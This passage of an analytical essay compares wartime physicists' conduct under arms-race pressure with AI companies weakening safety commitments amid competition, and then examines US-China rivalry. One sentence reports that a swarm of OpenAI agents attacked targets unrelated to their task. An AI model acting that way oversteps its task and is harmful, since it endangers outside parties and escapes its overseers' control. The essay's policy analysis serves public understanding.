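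Selection may also have shaped opinion among the scientists at Los Alamos. When Bethe visited around April 1950 and defended the committee's advice, he met "almost universal hostility". Most of the wartime scientists had left by then, and those who had stayed or joined since were willing to build weapons in peacetime. But some scientists had also changed their minds. Bethe recalled that the Soviet refusal to accept international control of atomic energy had persuaded many of his former colleagues to return to weapons work, at least part-time.

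### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe's letters and articles show how one person reasoned throughout the episode. In October 1949, Teller asked him to work full-time on the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe decided not to. Two weeks after Truman's announcement, he wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he could not work on it in good conscience. *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the letter.

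By that summer Bethe was working on the hydrogen bomb. He wrote in 1954 that he had hoped to prove nobody could build such a bomb, which would have made both countries safer. In remarks added in 1982, he said he had been happy in 1950 when Ulam's calculations suggested that the original design might not be feasible. The new design ended his hope in 1951. That June he presented it to the advisory committee on Teller's behalf, and in 1952 he went to Los Alamos to help prepare the first test.

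He still thought the hydrogen bomb was a "calamity" and that the United States should have explored an agreement with the Soviets before going ahead. But once a country was in a race, he wrote, it clearly had to try to win. He could not understand some of his colleagues' enthusiasm for the project. In September 1952 he asked for the test to be held after the presidential election, partly because he feared politicians would lead the public to believe the country was invincible. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

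This is the clearest case here of rivalry changing someone's conduct without changing his values. Bethe stated his objection before he joined, repeated it after helping to build the weapon, and in 1995, with the Soviet Union gone, called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons. He had some reason to present himself as reluctant, but he wrote the 1950 letter before he had anything to excuse. His reluctance did not affect the bomb's development, however, and he thought the American decision had left the Soviets no choice but to follow.

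### Sakharov's mirror image

Andrei Sakharov did more than any other physicist to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he turned down offers of bomb work in 1946 and 1947, but in 1948 the authorities assigned him to it without asking. Stone (1994) writes that only the physicist Peter Kapitsa could refuse such work without dire consequences, and even he spent seven years under house arrest.

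Sakharov worked hard out of conviction rather than fear. In his memoirs, quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that "the total absorption, and the energy" were his own. He enjoyed the physics, but he says his main reason was an inner certainty that the work was indispensable. He wanted to make his country strong enough to keep the peace after a terrible war. In the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he recalls knowing that the work was inhuman but feeling like a soldier in a scientific war. After a successful test in 1953, the state gave him a Stalin Prize, the title Hero of Socialist Labour and a luxurious country house.

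Sakharov later described his position at the time as practically the same as Teller's, with the names of the countries swapped. Each man thought his own side needed the bomb because of the other side. Sakharov also noted that Teller had to argue against many of his colleagues, while he himself met no such opposition.

Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb while believing that it should not exist, whereas Sakharov says that in those years the question of whether the work helped to keep the peace "didn't even arise". When Stalin died in 1953, Sakharov mourned him despite knowing about many of his crimes. He wrote that because he had already given so much to the cause, he was unwittingly "creating an illusory world to justify myself". Sakharov is describing his own motivated reasoning, and his account supports the claim that competition can change what people believe and want. But propaganda, secrecy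 and a police state also influenced him, and he had absorbed communist ideology as a boy, long before the arms race.

Sakharov's views changed during the race. He became troubled by how many people the fallout from tests would harm, and in 1961 he objected to a new series of them. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, by Eisenhower and Sagdeev, reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, answered him in front of other officials at a banquet, saying, "Leave politics to us." Sakharov went on designing weapons, but in 1968 he published an essay abroad calling for cooperation with the West and intellectual freedom, and the authorities barred him from secret work. Rotblat took a similar path after the war, giving up nuclear physics for medical research and campaigning against nuclear weapons for decades. For both men, seeing the weapons up close seems to have strengthened the values that the race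 had pushed aside. Still, Sakharov never repented of building the bomb, and Rotblat could not promise that he would act differently another time.

Bethe and Sakharov disagreed about whether restraint could have prevented the hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought an agreement might have held, because each side would have detected the other's tests. Sakharov wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen any American pause as a trick or stupidity, and exploited it. Sakharov knew the Soviet system better than Bethe did, and his work on the weapon had begun more than a year before Truman's decision. However, he had no part in Stalin's deliberations, and nobody proposed such an agreement to Stalin.

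### Rivals who were weaker than they looked

The German bomb was only the first threat that turned out to be exaggerated. In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, and many Americans concluded that he had given away the hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Teller wrote that Fuchs had an important influence on the decision to build it. But Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, when the only design under serious study was one that Ulam later showed to be impractical. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) disputed that the Soviets could have developed a usable weapon from what Fuchs told them.

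The best-known false alarm is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind. In September 1961, satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States had several times as many.

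The mistaken belief in a missile gap helped Kennedy attack the Republicans' record on defence and helped missile manufacturers win orders. It also helped Khrushchev, who had boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages and wanted the Americans to believe it. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret flights over Soviet territory, but he could not publish the evidence without revealing the flights.

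The American armed services disagreed about Soviet missile strength in line with their own interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. All three had much the same evidence. Some officers may have exaggerated deliberately, but motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern among sincere officers, and it is impossible to tell from the estimates alone which happened. Either way, the services' competition for money helped sustain the arms race.

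The false belief had lasting effects. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. An official who believed the 1958 forecast could have supported all of those missiles without valuing peace any less. Wrong information about a rival can therefore lead people to act much as they would if they simply wanted to win.

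### Giving up biological weapons

Rivalry did not always prevent restraint. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviets to agree, and the American military destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons and came into force in 1975.

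Moral objections had some influence on the decision to give up biological weapons, and scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had lobbied for it. But the United States also sacrificed little military strength by it. Commanders doubted that germs would be reliable in battle, and the government worried that other countries would copy an American programme and acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The advisory committee had made a similar argument in 1949, that atomic bombs made the hydrogen bomb unnecessary, but this time the military largely accepted it. The episode shows that a state can uphold a value during an intense rivalry when it sacrifices little by doing so, but not that it would give up a weapon it considered decisive.

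The Soviet Union signed the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s, its leaders expanded their biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

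The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes a vaccine. Fermi and Rabi had also proposed a pledge without inspectors, but it covered a weapon that nobody could test in secret. The Soviet breach is thus a strong argument against relying on promises that others cannot check, but a weaker one against the agreement that Bethe wanted. American officials said publicly from 1980 that they suspected a violation, and the government spent more on defensive research, but it did not resume making biological weapons.

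False beliefs may have encouraged the Soviet programme as well. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme around the time Nixon was ending the real one. Ken Alibek, second in command at Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with an official delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States the following year. If his account of the visit is right, he had spent more than fifteen years making weapons to keep up with a programme that did not exist, though some experts think he exaggerated parts of his story, and he had reasons to please his new hosts.

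## How have AI companies' commitments changed under competition?

AI companies publish many of their promises, so outsiders can see which ones they later drop and what reasons they give. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each weakened or withdrawn a promise that could have put them at a disadvantage to rivals. But rivalry was also part of the reason people founded OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, the heads of both companies called for the industry to slow down.

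### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In May 2015, Sam Altman made a version of the replacement argument in an email to Elon Musk, which became public in a later lawsuit. He wrote that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit and became its co-chairs. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

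In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Typically, it would do so when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

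A company that would be glad to see a careful rival win has no reason to skip precautions to beat it. The same is true of teams without enmity in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. But OpenAI's Charter lets the company judge which rivals are careful and share its values. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety would not be enough to influence how AGI turns out.

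To keep up with competitors, OpenAI soon needed more money than donors had offered. In December 2018, Elon Musk, who had left the board, warned OpenAI's leaders by email that even several hundred million dollars would not make them relevant next to Google, and that they needed billions a year. Three months later, OpenAI (2019) announced a profit-making arm, controlled by the non-profit's board, to pay for computing and staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The investors' paperwork opened with a prominent warning that OpenAI's Charter came first, even at the expense of their stake. OpenAI still planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products, but it released its first product in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

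OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described both the profit cap and the Charter's promise as safeguards. Without a cap, the company might be tempted to pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025, having argued that the change would let it raise "the capital required to accomplish our mission".

OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and the non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit also has a safety committee that can halt the release of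 a model. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed the rule on directors in its *November update*.

However, the non-profit's incentives have changed. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, pointed out that the non-profit would have more to give away the more the company succeeded. So although the non-profit can stop a release, it loses money for its charitable work if doing so lets a rival pull ahead.

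OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival remains in its Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the company will use. But the agreement's list of changes that require 21 days' notice doesn't include edits to the Charter.

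By then OpenAI had newer principles. Altman (2026) listed five in *Our principles* in April, and none includes the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman did write that he expected OpenAI would at times need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, which keeps part of the idea but drops the commitment to stop competing. He also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not mention this change. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

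Changes in OpenAI's wording have attracted more attention than they deserve. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI cut nearly all of the statement in 2024, including every reference to safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the cut with the move to a for-profit structure. But the remaining text, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, is almost identical to the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, and that sentence does not mention safety either. Removing the cap on investors' returns is better evidence that OpenAI's purpose changed, because it gave investors a claim they did not have before.

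### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew it. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons. He said Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

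The pledge seems to have cost Google potential revenue. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Microsoft won the contract, although the Pentagon later cancelled it.

In February 2025, Google removed the whole list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Pichai was chief executive when Google made the pledge and when the company dropped it, so a change of leadership does not explain the decision. Hassabis had personally signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

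Google's executives may never have valued the ban for its own sake. They adopted it under pressure from employees whom rivals wanted to hire, and that pressure had weakened by 2024, when Google dismissed dozens of workers who protested against a cloud contract with Israel. If the executives never valued the ban itself, then competition for staff helped create it and competition for military work and national leadership helped end it, while their values changed little.

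### Anthropic's promise to pause

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its 2023 promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In those cases, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate.

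Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists other changes the company made before 2026. It allowed six months instead of three between full assessments of its models. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger in advance, and no longer required its security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. For example, it had found that assessments every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It did not mention competitors in its reasons, but each change also made it easier to keep up with them.

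Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) was the first to give competition as the main reason for changing commitments. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to keep out a major state's hackers, for instance, moved from the first list to the second. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew the promise because it expected competitive pressure, and had not yet had to choose between keeping the promise and falling behind.

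Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, disliked the change at first. They reasoned that a company that broke a promise to pause would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while one that published a report admitting to high risks probably wouldn't. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it was.

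They came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave the field to others. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to play down the danger of its own models. Or it could admit that it probably wouldn't pause alone, and publish more about the risks. They thought the last option was best, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They had also doubted that it would ever pause. Even so, they thought Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was.

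The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to look too closely at its own models, because declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have forced it to add expensive protections or stop. A New York garage has a similar reason to be lenient when inspecting a polluting car. Dropping the requirement may make Anthropic's reports more honest, but it also means that an alarming report has fewer consequences.

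Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards unless a rival was careless, but its current policy promises them only if its rivals are careful or far behind. These conditions apply only to very advanced models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at a similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

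This is close to the restraint that works in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm stops if it sees the other stop. It requires good information about rivals, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough to tell whether the conditions apply. Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and gave a trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped guaranteeing all ordinary staff an unredacted copy of its risk reports, and instead promised one to at least 200 employees.

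| Promise | What happened to it | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015): no need to make a financial return | Profit-making arm in 2019, no cap on returns from 2025 | The mission needs more capital |
| OpenAI (2018): stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | Still published in June 2026, but absent from the new principles | None given |
| Google (2018): no weapons | Removed in 2025 | Global competition, and the belief that democracies should lead |
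| Anthropic (2023): pause if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped in 2026 | Careless rivals would set the pace |

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and makes safety something that rivals compete on. Amodei's November essay explains how this works in hiring. When candidates join his company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He reports similar effects through customers and the media.

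This is the argument about ethical customers applied to employees. It should work best for practices that candidates can see from outside and care about. It also gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, since Amodei thinks a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that the company has made many mistakes in balancing these effects.

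Some evidence supports him. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and GovAI counts 11 others that have adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies. But governments, as well as hiring and imitation, helped the idea spread, notably at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 where 16 companies promised to publish such policies.

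Companies can copy weaker promises too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the same revision. OpenAI's exception resembles the one Anthropic had widened six months earlier, though the two companies may have arrived at it separately. If every company reserves the right to match the least careful one, a single careless release can lead all of them to relax their requirements.

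### When staying ahead looks like a good deed

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team there and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes Anthropic's employees and leaders as sincerely altruistic, but argues that their altruism makes compromises on safety easier to justify. People who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have a moral reason to keep it ahead.

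According to Zarkesh's letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. The letter also says the company conceded to competition by ending its promise to pause and by continuing to let some business customers use its models without Anthropic keeping their data.

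Whether a company thinks it should skip a safety precaution can depend heavily on its opinion of its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company believes its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30% chance. If it takes every precaution, it is equally likely to finish first or second, so it puts the overall risk at 20%. Skipping one precaution would raise the risk from its own AI to 15%, but would also raise its chance of finishing first to 80%. The overall risk would then fall to 18%, so skipping the precaution would seem responsible.

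If the rival's AI had only a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, skipping the precaution would raise the overall risk from 12.5% to 15%. With these numbers, the company can justify skipping it only if it thinks the rival's AI has more than about a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe. And if the rival reasons the same way, both skip the precaution and neither gets ahead. Teller and Sakharov used similar reasoning to justify their work on the hydrogen bomb.

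Anyone who has justified the race by competitors' faults has a reason not to think better of them. In Zarkesh's words, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh describes having reasoned this way, and realising how motivated the reasoning was only after leaving and talking to people at other companies. The letter also criticises Anthropic's hawkish view of China. OpenAI's Charter could fail for the same reason, since a company with a low opinion of its rivals will never find one that it thinks deserves its help.

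The letter comes from one former employee, who may want to justify the decision to leave. It does not show that Anthropic has misjudged any particular rival, and some rivals may be less careful. Still, Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for part of this period and credits it with making sacrifices as well as criticizing it. The mechanism does not require greed or a love of winning, so evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere does not count against it.

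### The calls to slow down

Events in 2026 suggest that concern about safety has persisted at leading AI companies despite competition. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

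The signatories were in effect making the conduct claim about their own employers. Signing carried little risk, however, because some of their bosses had signed too, and the statement asked for the means to slow down, not for anyone to slow down yet. The statement is also not evidence of what colleagues who did not sign think. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, still gives talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that they keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Some of the most worried employees have left, including Kokotajlo, Zarkesh and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI who warned in September that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Such departures could change a company's outlook because the employees who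 remain would be less worried on average.

In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets unrelated to their task. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about making AI safe. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Slowing down would depend on other companies and governments, and some kinds of agreement between competitors might be illegal without government support. Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Altman also argued for a slower pace and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action.

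In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Zarkesh, it also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The delay set Anthropic back against its rivals, so it is better evidence of its commitment than an essay. But one company's delay can have almost no effect while others carry on. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

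OpenAI made a different kind of concession by publishing figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zarkesh explains that companies guard such figures closely and that OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would publish theirs. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

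Within days, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Zarkesh had predicted reasonable objections to almost any metric, and warned that even Anthropic might find it hard to separate them from its commercial interests. Kaplan's objection is probably still sound, since Zarkesh also calls the measure a very rough guide to the harm a model could do. Zarkesh had also feared that Anthropic would find it difficult to return a rival's gesture of trust, but it did so by publishing its figures.

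Critics suspect that the calls to slow down serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent inside a company that might later hire them at several times their salary. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture".

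A shared slowdown benefits the leading company by making it harder to overtake. But Altman and Musk also welcomed Amodei's September proposal, even though their companies were behind, according to Karpf. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a proposal can be both self-interested and honest. A proposal would be more convincing if it would hurt the company making it more than its rivals, and none of these proposals clearly meets that standard.

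### Was competition the cause?

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), a study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, is the most direct attempt to compare several companies. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company's formal ethical oversight makes little difference to its decisions. All four companies had public principles and staff responsible for them, and Frimpong found none that openly rejected ethics. According to the study, however, the staff at each company mostly advised, lacked the power to change major decisions and had less time for review as competition intensified.

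The method cannot show that competition was responsible. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they had documented controversies, so a company whose ethics staff had kept their influence was unlikely to be included. The study has no comparison group of AI companies under little pressure, and it relies on one person's interpretation of public documents and press reports. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the case as a sign that established oversight can come under strain. The timing at Google also fits poorly with competition as the explanation, because two of the company's best-known ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the rush to release chatbots.

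The need for capital is one alternative explanation. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was taking investors' money because of the cost of computing. A laboratory with no rivals would also have had to pay for computers, but it could have taken longer. OpenAI had decided to scale up much faster than it first planned, and Musk's email suggests that Google was one reason for the hurry. Investors also create pressure once they have paid. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they could justify only with better and better models. But lack of money can't explain why Google gave up its pledge on weapons, because it had ample profits to pay for AI.

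Changed views of the risk explain some decisions well. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared how people would use it. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", and says OpenAI learned from the experience to release its systems gradually so that society could adapt. Someone who learns that a danger was smaller than expected can relax a rule without caring any less about safety.

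That explanation does not fit the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. The company did not claim in February 2026 that its models had turned out to be less dangerous, and by September Amodei thought the danger was growing. Instead, the company had stopped expecting its competitors to pause too, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thought that sufficient regulation did not look likely, as GovAI reports. Competition is a more plausible explanation here than for the other promises, although it acted through the company's forecast of what others would do, and the company had an interest in making that forecast pessimistic.

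Ambition is the hardest cause to rule out, because someone who wants to be first has good reason to blame a rival. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", as Euronews reports, and that the answer is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Someone could sincerely believe that and still want to be the person who shares it.

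The dates and records of particular decisions would provide better evidence. If competition is the cause, companies should relax their safeguards soon after a rival's advance and restore them when they have a secure lead. A company that had changed its mind about the risk would keep the new policy whether it was ahead or behind, and an ambitious one would keep racing even with a long lead. Internal emails, which lawsuits have already made public at OpenAI and Meta, can show what executives were discussing at the time. Anthropic's delay in November came when, by Karpf's account, it was ahead. This is consistent with competition having changed only its conduct, but a leader that wanted to protect its position could have done the same. Seeing whether Anthropic is still willing to delay after a rival overtakes it would help distinguish between these two explanations.

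## Does rivalry between the United States and China give AI developers zero-sum aims?

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that democracies should lead in AI, and they usually name China as the rival. Leading is a zero-sum goal, but they mostly describe it as a means to other ends, such as security or time to make AI safe. Someone who wants a lead only for those reasons would have no reason to want it if they could get security or time another way.

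### Why a state might refuse a good deal

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states often turn down agreements that would benefit them. No world government protects them from one another, so a partner that gains more today may use its extra strength against them later. He wrote a state's payoff as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Grieco thought that k is larger between old enemies than between allies, but never zero.

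Suppose an agreement would give one country 6 and another 4, while each would get 3 without it. The second country values the agreement at 4 − 2k, where 2 is the gap between the two payoffs and k is the weight the country gives to that gap. If k is more than 0.5, the country refuses, even though the agreement would make it richer.

An equal split removes that objection, but each side still fears that the other will cheat. In the earlier example, two developers can each work carefully or rush. If one breaks an agreement to take care, it gets 7 instead of 6, and the other gets 2. A developer that cares only about its own result gains 1 by cheating. If k is 1, a developer gains 6, because being 5 ahead is worth another 5. Rivals who care this much about the gap between them need much better inspection, or much heavier penalties, to make the same agreement hold.

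Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter less when there are more states. If an agreement gives one country a gain of 4 and its partner a gain of 2, the partner falls behind its only rival in a world of two countries, but in a world of six similar countries it also moves ahead of the four outside the agreement. This argument offers little reassurance about AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

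Robert Powell argued the same year that unequal gains matter when they can be turned into force. The states in his model care only about their own results, yet they refuse an unequal deal if the partner could use its extra gain to attack them with few losses. They accept if the losses from war would be too great to make an attack worthwhile. Grieco's formula treats the worry about falling behind as part of what a state wants, whereas in Powell's model the worry is a response to danger and would fade if the danger did.

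### Which prizes only one country can win

Amodei believes that AI can be turned into military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines AI systems equivalent to a country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

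In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. The outcome of a war also depends on factories, energy, minerals and alliances, which a slightly better model does not supply.

A lead may not last long either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"; Zhou Li, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, came fourth of 189 in one independent ranking. But two countries with equally good models can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Anthropic's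 policy paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028 argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for frontier models. Even a small lead could also grow if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

| Prize | Can both countries have it? |
|---|---|
| A military advantage over the other | No |
| Being first to a capability that decides a conflict | No |
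| Sales of AI to other countries | Partly, because the market is growing |
| New medicines and faster economic growth | Yes |
| Avoiding an AI accident that crosses borders | Yes, and each depends on the other's care |

The same chips can train a model that designs drugs and one that directs drones, so a country cannot easily share AI's medical benefits while keeping the military ones to itself. Amodei wants to do both through a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and deny chips to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

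### From fearing a race to wanting a lead

In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* contrasts this warning with his later position and calls him a staunch proponent of winning the race. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Amodei wrote that American limits on chip exports had become even more "existentially important". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quotes his fear that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

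Weeks later, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could support the controls after years of warnings about racing. He replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". If the countries were level, both would have good reason to keep pushing ahead, and neither could risk slowing down to be careful. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. It could build such a lead by speeding up, which would leave less time for care, or by holding China back. He preferred to rely partly on holding China back, though he said the plan might be futile.

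Amodei also said he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, and was only now talking about it. If so, his values may have changed less than his public statements did. His concern about racing in 2017 is compatible with wanting a lead in 2025 if he thinks a large lead is the best way to avoid a close race.

The United States and China cannot each be two years ahead of the other. If careful developers in each country want a safety margin over the other country, they will race for it, even if none of them enjoys winning. Zarkesh's criticism of hawkish views at Anthropic applies here too, because the less American developers trust Chinese ones, the larger the margin they will think they need.

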